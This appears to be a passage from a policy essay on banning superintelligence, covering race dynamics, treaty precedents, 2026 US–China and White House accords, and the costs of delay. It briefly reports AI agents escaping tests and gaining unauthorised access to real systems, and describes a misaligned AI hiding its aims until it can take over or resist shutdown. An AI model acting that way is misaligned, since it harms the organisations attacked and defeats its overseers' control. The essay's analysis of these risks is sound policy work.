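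These numbers are invented and the game is simplified. Each state acts like a single person, chooses once at the same time as its rival, and cannot build slowly or cheat a little. Both states also agree about p, though real states might not. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% in 2023 and 10% in the latest round, one below the 8% threshold and one above it. President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government that puts the risk at 2% will build even if its rival has stopped, which gives a more worried rival a reason to build too.

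The most important assumption is that a second project adds no danger. Suppose instead that it has its own probability r of causing a takeover when the first project doesn't. Building is then worth 22(1 − p)(1 − r) − 20 to a state whose rival is already building, and holding back is worth 21(1 − p) − 20. Holding back is better if

r > 1/22

or about 4.5%, however dangerous the rival's project is. Someone who makes the race argument therefore has to believe that his own side would add almost no risk. He might be right if both projects would fail for the same reason, or if his own engineers were much more careful. He might also hope to finish first and stop a reckless rival, which the game doesn't allow for. But he can't simply point out that the rival is dangerous.

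In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman study a race in which each team decides how much care to take, and more care means slower progress. More teams and greater hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. Knowing how far the other teams have got can also raise the risk, because a team that sees it is slightly behind has a reason to take less care. Inspectors should therefore report whether a country is following the rule, but not how good its models are.

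Other countries could also undermine an agreement between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect most other states to join, partly for security and access to permitted AI and partly to avoid sanctions. That is plausible for countries that buy all their chips abroad, but less certain for a country that thinks the United States and China are trying to keep their advantage.

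Rival companies in the same country are much easier to deal with. A chief executive who would like to slow down but fears a competitor can ask for a law that slows down both companies.

### How earlier bans worked

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most encouraging precedent. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, and today nine countries have the weapons. The treaty isn't the only reason the number is so low. West Germany and Japan, for example, could rely on American protection instead of building a bomb. But the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors gave members some assurance that their neighbours weren't building bombs, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

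The treaty also failed in ways that matter for AI. Iraq was a member and let inspectors into the sites it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme elsewhere in the country. In 1997 the agency introduced stronger rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept those rules. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The treaty lets any member leave with three months' notice, which would be far too short for a takeover rule if the country that left already had the chips it needed.

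The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975 without inspectors. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The outside world learned how large the Soviet programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military cause of the outbreak in 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating a draft agreement on inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose drug companies' secrets.

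AI combines both problems. Chips are like enriched uranium because few factories can produce them and a large project needs many. A better training method is more like an anthrax culture because it is tiny, easy to copy and looks much like legitimate research. Inspectors could monitor the chips, but enforcers would probably need defectors to reveal forbidden research, as the West did with the Soviet programme.

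Governments have acted against the editing of human embryos without a treaty. When He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in November 2018, Chinese law didn't clearly make his work a crime, but in December 2019 a court still sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A third edited child had been born by then. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he didn't go ahead. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment.

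This is a better record than many people expected, but few people had much to gain from breaking the norm. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can avoid it by screening embryos instead of editing them. Even so, the norm is now under pressure from investors. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was reportedly one of its backers. The company says it wants to find out whether the technique is safe before anyone uses it. The profits from superintelligence would be much larger, so a norm against building it would face much more pressure from investors.

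### Shame as a substitute for police

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argued in a 2023 essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development*, that moral stigma could work faster than legislation. If most people came to see building superintelligence as shameful, talented graduates would avoid the work and investors would back away. Nobody would have to define superintelligence in a statute or count chips. Stigma can also cross borders more easily than police can, because scientists in Beijing and San Francisco publish in the same journals and care about one another's opinions.

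The gene-editing case partly supports Miller, because the condemnation began within hours of He's announcement and the law came later. But shame mostly affects people who want the approval of those who condemn them. An AI engineer in San Francisco may have friends who all work in the industry and admire him for his work. A military laboratory can hire people who care more about their country than about foreign opinion. Stigma may also drive out the most conscientious engineers first, so that more reckless ones do the work.

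Public hatred of a technology is also a poor guide to which work is dangerous. After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations and kept burning coal, whose air pollution kills far more people than nuclear power does. A public that had learned to hate AI might shut down a program that finds tumours in X-rays while a secret training run went ahead.

The Los Angeles Times reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Both worked in the industry when they said this, so any shame attached to the work is not yet strong enough to make people like them leave. They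 may also think they can do more good by staying.

Executives now condemn some of the outcomes that the takeover rule would forbid. VOA reports that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He also found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Meta is still developing AI, so for now the norm applies much more to what people say they want than to what they build.

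### Waiting for an accident

A norm may need a shock to strengthen it. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that AI safety work could backfire by preventing the small accidents that would frighten people into banning dangerous research. They suggest that campaigners should be ready to use an accident to win a ban. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper written with Peder Skjelbred at the University of Oslo, Sterri finds this plan ethically doubtful and unreliable.

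Letting accidents happen in the hope that they lead to a ban is ethically problematic because it sacrifices the victims for a ban that may never come. The plan is also unreliable. People will disagree about what an accident means, and if an AI system kills a few people, its makers can call it a technical fault and promise to fix it. An accident that nearly kills everyone may leave no time for a ban. And a misaligned AI that is planning a takeover might behave perfectly until it is strong enough to succeed, giving no warning.

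The incidents of 2026 were a partial test. Besides the July attack by OpenAI's agents, MeriTalk lists three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, and one in which a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in the test set-up. Sanders's office cited these incidents as a reason for the bill. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members, from both parties, also cited such escapes when they asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills. But Congress has not passed a ban, and the companies have treated the incidents largely as a problem of bad isolation and weak safeguards, which is roughly what the Oslo paper would lead one to expect.

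Sterri and Skjelbred think job losses would work better. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a technical fault, and trade unions already know how to organise across borders. If jobs disappeared quickly in many countries at once, they argue, workers could force governments to freeze AI at a level that no longer threatened their work, which would also protect everyone from takeover. If jobs disappeared slowly, people would blame themselves for not retraining, and politicians could placate them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who fear AI takeover might temporarily support faster automation and oppose measures that would soften it, such as taxes on AI or a universal basic income.

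Sterri and Skjelbred answer some obvious objections. They argue that allowing businesses to replace workers with machines is less bad than allowing a deadly accident, because businesses already do this and most people accept it if the workers get proper notice. Another objection is that the backlash might come too late, after a dangerous model exists. They reply that mass automation will probably come first, because AI companies need to sell products to keep their investors. They also admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, make wars more likely and give more skilled people a reason to misuse AI.

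Even so, this is bad advice. The campaigners would be asking for workers' support after quietly helping to make them poorer, and the paper acknowledges that the plan might collapse if anyone found out. Workers could also reasonably object to being used, for the same reason that people can object to companies that risk their lives without asking. And unions might settle for something that doesn't reduce the risk of takeover. An accountants' union, for example, would want a ban on AI accountants, but it might not object if a company trained a far more powerful model and didn't sell it.

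Campaigners can make an honest version of the same argument. They can support workers who are losing their jobs now, and tell them that the companies replacing them are also risking everyone's lives.

### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for AI companies to show their most advanced models to the government before release. ExecutiveGov describes the process as voluntary. A company could therefore withhold its most dangerous model from the government without breaking any rule.

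In September several company leaders asked for more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, agree on the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to stop if the other went ahead. Major AI companies had said they would pause if their systems became too hard to operate safely, but Sanders's office complained that none had taken "meaningful steps" to back this up.

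On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name his administration prefers for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out what each company is supposed to do:

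- monitor its models during training and use, and make sure that they don't break into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check these controls and get problems fixed
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

These are sensible measures, and the promise about break-ins responds directly to what happened in July. But the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or a standard way of testing, so each company can choose its own. It sets no limit on what anyone may build, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty, so F in the deterrence sum is zero. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish what they find, because customers, journalists and legislators could then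 act on it.

An executive order signed the same day directed government departments to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and called for a federal definition within 60 days. This could make a takeover rule harder to write, because if "super intelligence" comes to mean any AI, a law against superintelligence would seem to ban ordinary AI such as spam filters.

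The United States and China have agreed mainly to talk. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described their plan for a channel to warn each other of dangers. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

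A warning channel is worth having because, if an American model got loose and attacked a Chinese power station, Chinese generals might otherwise think the United States had done it on purpose. But a week later it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also works only if someone notices the incident, and OpenAI's agents had been active for weeks before the company realised what they were doing.

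Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would greatly extend what Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would block one route to AI takeover, in which a country gives its weapons to a system that later turns them on people. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Compliance would also be very hard to check, since an officer who approved a machine's plan in two seconds would count as involved.

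Xi went further in one respect by calling on both countries to make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. This is close to the purpose of the takeover rule, but his call included no limit on training or offer of inspections.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's use of advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough and that China had threatened countermeasures. Export controls could one day help enforce a takeover rule against countries that refused to join it. At present they mostly give China another reason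 to make its own chips, which international inspectors would find harder to track.

Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they wanted to make a later agreement easier, they could start with a much smaller step than a ban, such as telling each other where their largest data centres are. Spy satellites have probably found most of them already, so neither side would reveal much, and each could check whether the other had told the truth.

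## Counting the benefits the rule would delay

If the United States and China agreed on a ban and enforced it, people would go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness and old age. Anyone who supports a ban also has to count the deaths that the technology might have prevented.

### The case against waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rejecting the common comparison to Russian roulette. A patient with badly blocked arteries faces a small risk of dying each day, and the risk adds up. An operation might kill him at once, but if it works he gains many healthy years. Superintelligence could regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, reverse ageing, and help governments avoid wars. On this view a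 ban isn't the safe option, because ageing is already a fatal condition for everyone now alive.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues that AI could also protect against other disasters. His July 2026 article in Persuasion, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, replies to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence. Kaplan grants that someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but he says the same AI could design a vaccine, perhaps one that works against all such viruses. He thinks AI might also help with asteroids, climate change and the collapse of power grids or food supplies. More than a million people die on the roads each year, and he expects self-driving vehicles to prevent 80 to 90% of the harm.

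Faster economic growth is another benefit the rule would delay. An economy that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to double, while one that grows by 10% takes about seven. For a family that can't afford a doctor, that difference could decide whether the parents escape poverty or only their grandchildren do.

### How much safety a year has to buy

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. The United Nations' 2024 estimates give a similar total, and a world population of about 8.2 billion. Round the deaths down to 60 million and suppose that advanced AI could prevent half of them. A year's delay then costs 30 million lives. If a takeover would kill everyone, the delay saves more lives than it costs when it reduces the risk of takeover by more than

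30,000,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.0037

or about 0.37 percentage points. A fall from 10% to 9.6% would be enough.

Slow hospitals and clinical trials wouldn't much reduce the number of deaths the delay causes. If new cures took twenty years to reach everyone, a one-year delay would move the whole improvement back by a year. About 30 million extra people would still die, but those deaths would happen later than if the cures spread immediately.

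Other assumptions do change the result:

| Assumption | Lives the delay costs | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents half of 60 million deaths a year | 30 million | 0.37 |
| AI prevents all 62 million | 62 million | 0.76 |
| AI prevents 5% of 60 million | 3 million | 0.04 |
| AI prevents half, but safer AI could do four fifths of that | 6 million | 0.07 |
| AI prevents half, and a takeover kills only half of humanity | 30 million | 0.73 |
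| AI prevents half, and 100 billion future people count too | 30 million | 0.03 |
| AI prevents half, and the delay lasts ten years | 300 million | 3.7 |

One could also count years of life instead of lives. Most people who die are old. If a cure would give each of them 15 more years, while the average person would lose 40 in a takeover, the cut needed in the basic case falls to 0.14 points. But if AI could stop ageing, an 80-year-old who died just before the cure would lose as much as anyone else, and the figure would return to 0.37. This arithmetic leaves out a takeover that killed nobody, so anyone who objects to losing self-government has to add that loss separately.

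Counting protection against other disasters raises the figure. If superintelligence would remove a yearly 0.1% chance that a war or plague kills everyone, a year's delay has to cut the risk of takeover by another 0.1 percentage points. The asteroids Kaplan mentions add almost nothing, because one as large as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth only once every 100 million years or so, and in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

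Whether a year's delay is worth these losses depends on how much safer AI becomes in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 10% today, and each year of research removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. The first year cuts the risk by one percentage point, nearly three times what the basic case requires. Waiting remains worthwhile for about nine and a half years, until the risk is down to 3.7% and another year would lose more lives than it saved. If research removes only a fiftieth of the risk each year, even the first year isn't worth it. If the risk starts at just 1%, even removing a third of it in a year would not be enough to justify the delay. And if a ban drove the work into secret laboratories, delay could increase the risk.

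The answer depends mainly on how much a year's delay would reduce the risk of takeover. It might cut the risk by several percentage points or not at all, while optimists and pessimists about medicine differ by a factor of about 20 in the table. Supporters of a ban therefore need a plan for using the time. If everyone stopped building dangerous AI but nobody studied how to make it safe, people would die during the delay for no benefit.

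### Jones on wealth and longer lives

The break-even calculation leaves out money. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth.

In his simplest model, people use a powerful AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, and in each year there is a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. If consumption starts at c₀, then after T years

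consumption = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

Another year of AI brings more growth but puts everyone's life at risk again. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. People should stop using the AI when

v = g / δ

Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests they value a year of life at about $250,000. They each consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10. So they should keep accepting that risk until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption.

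How rich that is depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Economists measure this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, whether she starts with $1,000 or $1 million. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Jones (2025) illustrates the idea in a set of slides by saying that we don't need a fourth flat-screen television.

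| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. That is below 6, so people should stop at once whatever γ is.

The average also hides a conflict between rich and poor people over how much risk to accept. With γ at 2, the average American should accept a year of 10% growth if it carries a risk below about 1.7%. Someone who consumes half as much should accept a risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice as much should accept less than 0.8%. A rich country that bans AI for everyone's safety may therefore be imposing its caution on poorer people who would accept more risk.

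Jones then considers a single risk that people run only once, when they first use the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, cures matter far more than wealth. Even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because buying more things can't make people much happier. Longer life doesn't have the same limit, and someone who might die of cancer can compare that risk directly with the risk of dying because of AI. The median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10%. At that risk, a society with a γ of 2 should refuse an AI that only makes it rich but accept one that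 also halves the death rate.

That is a serious problem for a permanent ban, but not for a temporary one, because the model compares using AI now with never using it. A society that would accept a 29% risk rather than give up longer lives forever should still wait if five years of research would bring the risk down to 10%. Jones acknowledges that delay may be better while the risk is falling. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of a pause to the model, and in the results as corrected in August 2025, a pause is sometimes best. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), accepting a risk of a few percent can still be rational, and people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher one.

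Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), strengthens the case for spending on safety. It finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones also points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

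Jones (2026) also doubts that the growth will come soon. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* argues that "weak links", the tasks that machines still do badly, hold an economy back. For example, a computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person has to decide which one. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so on this reasoning an unlimited supply of it would make Americans only about 2% richer. Past experience gives the argument some support. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Chris Tonetti attribute around half of past growth to automation, yet growth never accelerated dramatically. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) concludes that AI will add only modestly to growth over that period.

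Weak links don't slow the dangers in the same way. An AI that was superhuman only at programming couldn't run a hospital, but a criminal could use it to break into a bank or a virus laboratory. If Jones is right, the risks may arrive well before most of the economic benefits, and a short delay would reduce near-term growth only slightly.

### Bostrom's two answers

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that each second's delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the potential for at least 100 trillion human lives. He still ranked safety above speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose only 1% of that time, so a delay that long would be worth accepting to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

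This depends on counting people who may never exist, which contractualists refuse to do, and on assuming that extinction would end everything valuable. Someone who expected conscious machines to lead wonderful lives after a takeover would consider extinction a much smaller loss.

Counting future people doesn't always favour caution either. When Jones gave the distant future much more weight and assumed AI would halve the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rose above 90%, because later generations would live longer too. But he was again comparing AI now with no AI ever, while Bostrom's early essay compared settling space now with settling it later.

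The 2026 paper sets future people aside and asks what would be best for those now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build it, and x is the risk that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

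(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure shows the limits of judging by an average. A treatment that was certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and gave the other three 1,400 years would also raise average life expectancy, from 40 years to 42, but no decent doctor would offer it. Jones's model also relies on averaging, so it treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people see a difference, which could justify more caution.

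Bostrom's models of timing are more useful, because they allow people to wait. The simplest gives the best delay as

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the logarithm is negative, the best delay is zero. At a starting risk of 50%, the formula recommends waiting about nine years if research removes a tenth of the risk each year. If research removes nine tenths each year, less than two years is enough. If it removes only a hundredth, people should go ahead at once, since waiting barely helps and they keep dying.

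But he sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match the average of 40 remaining years. In a population of 8.2 billion, that means about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Many people alive today are young and will die decades from now, so the model overstates the harm of short delays. If the starting risk is 10% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best choice under his formula is to launch immediately. With the actual death rate of about 0.76%, the best choice is to wait nearly five years, or slightly less once we allow for people getting older.

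The paper then considers more realistic models, in which people care less about distant years or learn from safety tests. Bostrom summarises the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that it is often best to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it, because researchers can learn most from the real system.

The advice assumes that the danger starts at release. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July, so a system can do damage while engineers are still studying it. A far more capable one might take over at that stage. Bostrom may be right that late research is the most valuable, but the takeover rule would have to apply before anyone built the system, when he advises people to hurry.

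The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this sort of acceleration "abhorrent". He is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before he turns 65, although on Bostrom's reasoning older people should generally prefer an earlier launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that its analysis doesn't imply support for any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply evidently by Bostrom adds that counting only existing people isn't the view he would endorse all things considered. So the difference between his two papers shows how much the best speed depends on which people are counted, and isn't evidence that Bostrom changed his mind.

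### Whether AI tools would be enough

Supporters of a ban often reply that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable but never has high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence all at once. A program that designs proteins better than any chemist would qualify, because it can't do anything else. He thinks such tools could transform medicine and science while people stay in charge.

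Kaplan's best examples support Aguirre. One is the self-driving car, which only needs to know about roads. Kaplan also reports that researchers across Stanford say AI is speeding up their work, and he credits "merely the current early wave of AI systems" for this, not superintelligence.

By 2026 there was good evidence that some narrow AI systems were beneficial. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers than those who didn't, and had 44% less reading to do. Researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven by its cars with human driving in the same cities and found roughly 80% fewer crashes that injured someone. The reduction is close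 to what Kaplan predicted, though Waymo was studying its own cars in cities it had chosen.

The evidence on drugs is weaker. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of a drug it had developed with AI for a deadly lung disease. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo got slightly worse. But the trial had only 71 patients and was too short to show that the drug saves lives. None of these systems has visibly lowered the world's death rate.

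Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. Superintelligence would face some of the same obstacles. It might design better drugs, but doctors would still have to find out whether they were safe. Many deaths also have little to do with a lack of medical knowledge. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have had drugs that cure it since the middle of the 20th century. People with tuberculosis need money and clinics, which governments could provide under any version of the rule.

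The reply is weakest on ageing. Nobody knows whether a collection of narrow tools could stop it, and Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years assumes that it is stopped. It's reasonable to claim that tools can deliver a large part of the medical benefits of the next decade or two, but not that they can deliver everything a superintelligence might. If they can deliver four fifths of that, a year's delay leads to 6 million deaths in the basic case instead of 30 million. Six million is still about the population of Denmark, but the lower figure makes the rule much easier to defend.

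The reply that tools are enough also works only if the rule permits those tools. AlphaFold 2 took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, far below the 10²⁴ at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. But ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴, so it would have needed an exemption. The House bill's temporary pause would also stop companies from modifying many of the large general models that researchers already use.

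### Surveillance, power and stagnation

Enforcing the rule would also have drawbacks. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes a control apparatus that pushes society toward totalitarianism, and he thinks a tightly enforced global ban carries some risk of this. The danger depends heavily on what the enforcers monitor. Inspectors can count chips in data centres without reading anyone's messages, but to look for forbidden ideas about training they would have to question researchers, and might soon want to read their emails and search their laptops.

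Limiting enforcement to chips would protect privacy, but if training methods kept improving during a pause, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended. If the computation needed kept falling to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after five years one chip could do what takes 243 today. A company could make several years' progress in its first training run after the pause. Governments could prevent this by raising the limit gradually, but they would be under pressure from every company that had been waiting.

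The enforcing body could also become too powerful. It could be set up like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has no army and can't arrest anyone. But it would be far more dangerous if it also ran the only advanced systems that the rule allowed, because its leaders could use them to seize power. An exemption for national security would create a similar risk. Bostrom warns that it would move work on advanced AI from companies to armed forces, where the public could see less of it and plotters could use it in a coup.

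However, doing without the rule wouldn't keep people free from surveillance. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, warns that AI at or above the human level would allow mass surveillance and put enormous power in the hands of a few companies. Governments that had such AI could watch every citizen at once, which no chip inspector could do. The chapter is one-sided, since it describes what could go wrong in a world with few safeguards. But anyone who opposes the rule in the name of liberty should compare life under the rule with that world, not with the present one.

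A ban that nobody ever lifted would forgo the most benefits. At 30 million lives a year, a century of delay would lose 3 billion lives, and the ban would have to cut the risk of takeover by about 37 percentage points to make up for them. "Stagnation" may be too strong a word, since the American economy grew by about 2% a year for 150 years without superintelligence. Another century at that rate would make people about seven times richer, but they would still grow old and die unless narrower tools or ordinary medicine prevented it.

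Temporary rules can easily last too long. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise, and no president ordered the ban's repeal until 2025, although engineers had worked for decades on quieter aircraft. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but puts it off each time he reaches the edge. A rule could keep being extended even if nobody was weak-willed. If the people in charge were always healthy and had decades left to live, each new group would have good reasons of its own to wait, and the patients who disagreed would die before the next decision.

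## Deciding when the rule should end or what could replace it

A takeover rule is harder to extend out of habit if legislators decide at the start what would end it. The rule could be permanent, or it could be lifted once scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and the public consents. A regulator could instead approve systems one at a time. Some philosophers and lawyers would rather replace the ban with legal rights for AI systems, so that the systems have less reason to take over.

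### A ban with no end

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The ban has no condition for lifting it. But a permanent American law lasts only until Congress repeals it. If each new Congress had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of repeal within 50 years would be

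1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.72

or about 72%.

Congress would decide when to end the ban, and no particular evidence would be required. It could repeal the ban after a real advance in safety, or after an election in which AI companies had paid for the winning campaigns. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, the ban would still stay in force until Congress repealed it. Sen. Bernie Sanders said in a press release from his office that the ban was meant to stop "systems that humanity cannot fully control", but he and Casar define the forbidden systems mainly by ability, so the ban would also cover a superhuman system that people had learned to control.

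The ban on mining in Antarctica is a better model. The treaty that contains it took effect in 1998 and has no expiry date. After 50 years, any country with a vote in Antarctic affairs can call a conference to review the treaty, but the ban stays until binding rules on mining are in force. A takeover rule could work the same way, with a shorter wait before the first review. A review date is safer than an expiry date, because a rule with an expiry date ends even if nobody has learned anything by then.

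### Scientific consensus and public consent

The October 2025 statement requires both scientific consensus and public support, but it doesn't specify who decides when they exist. A government might ask a national academy of sciences, while a company might run its own survey and declare the condition met.

Some evidence would be more informative than a vote among scientists. For example, one team could train a model to pursue a secret goal and challenge other teams to find it. If the other teams kept succeeding as models grew more capable, they would have some reason to trust their methods on the next model. They still couldn't be sure the methods would work on a superintelligence, because nobody could test them on one without building it. Scientists who insisted on direct evidence would never agree, so the condition might never be met.

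Companies could also influence the consensus without bribing anyone, since they employ many of the experts and pay for much of the research. People who think the work is too dangerous tend to leave the field, so a survey of those who remain would find less worry. Scientists can also change their minds about a limit once it gets in their way. In 1990 Britain made it illegal to grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. This hardly restricted researchers while no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams came close, and five years later the main international society of stem cell researchers stopped recommending a flat ban. The society may have had good reasons, but it represented the scientists who wanted to do the experiments.

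Public consent is easier to organise if legislators vote on it. Polls are a poor substitute because support for an AI ban can fall by two thirds when the pollster offers a different alternative. To change Sweden's constitution, parliament must pass the same amendment twice, with a general election in between. If lifting the takeover rule required the same, a company would have to win over two parliaments, and voters could remove the first one before the change took effect. Even then, only one country would have consented to a risk that everyone on Earth would share.

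### Approval by a regulator

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end once a new federal agency is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. Advised by a board of experts, the agency would monitor advanced systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command. The agency's review would give companies a clearer test than a consensus of scientists would, because they would know whom to ask and what to show.

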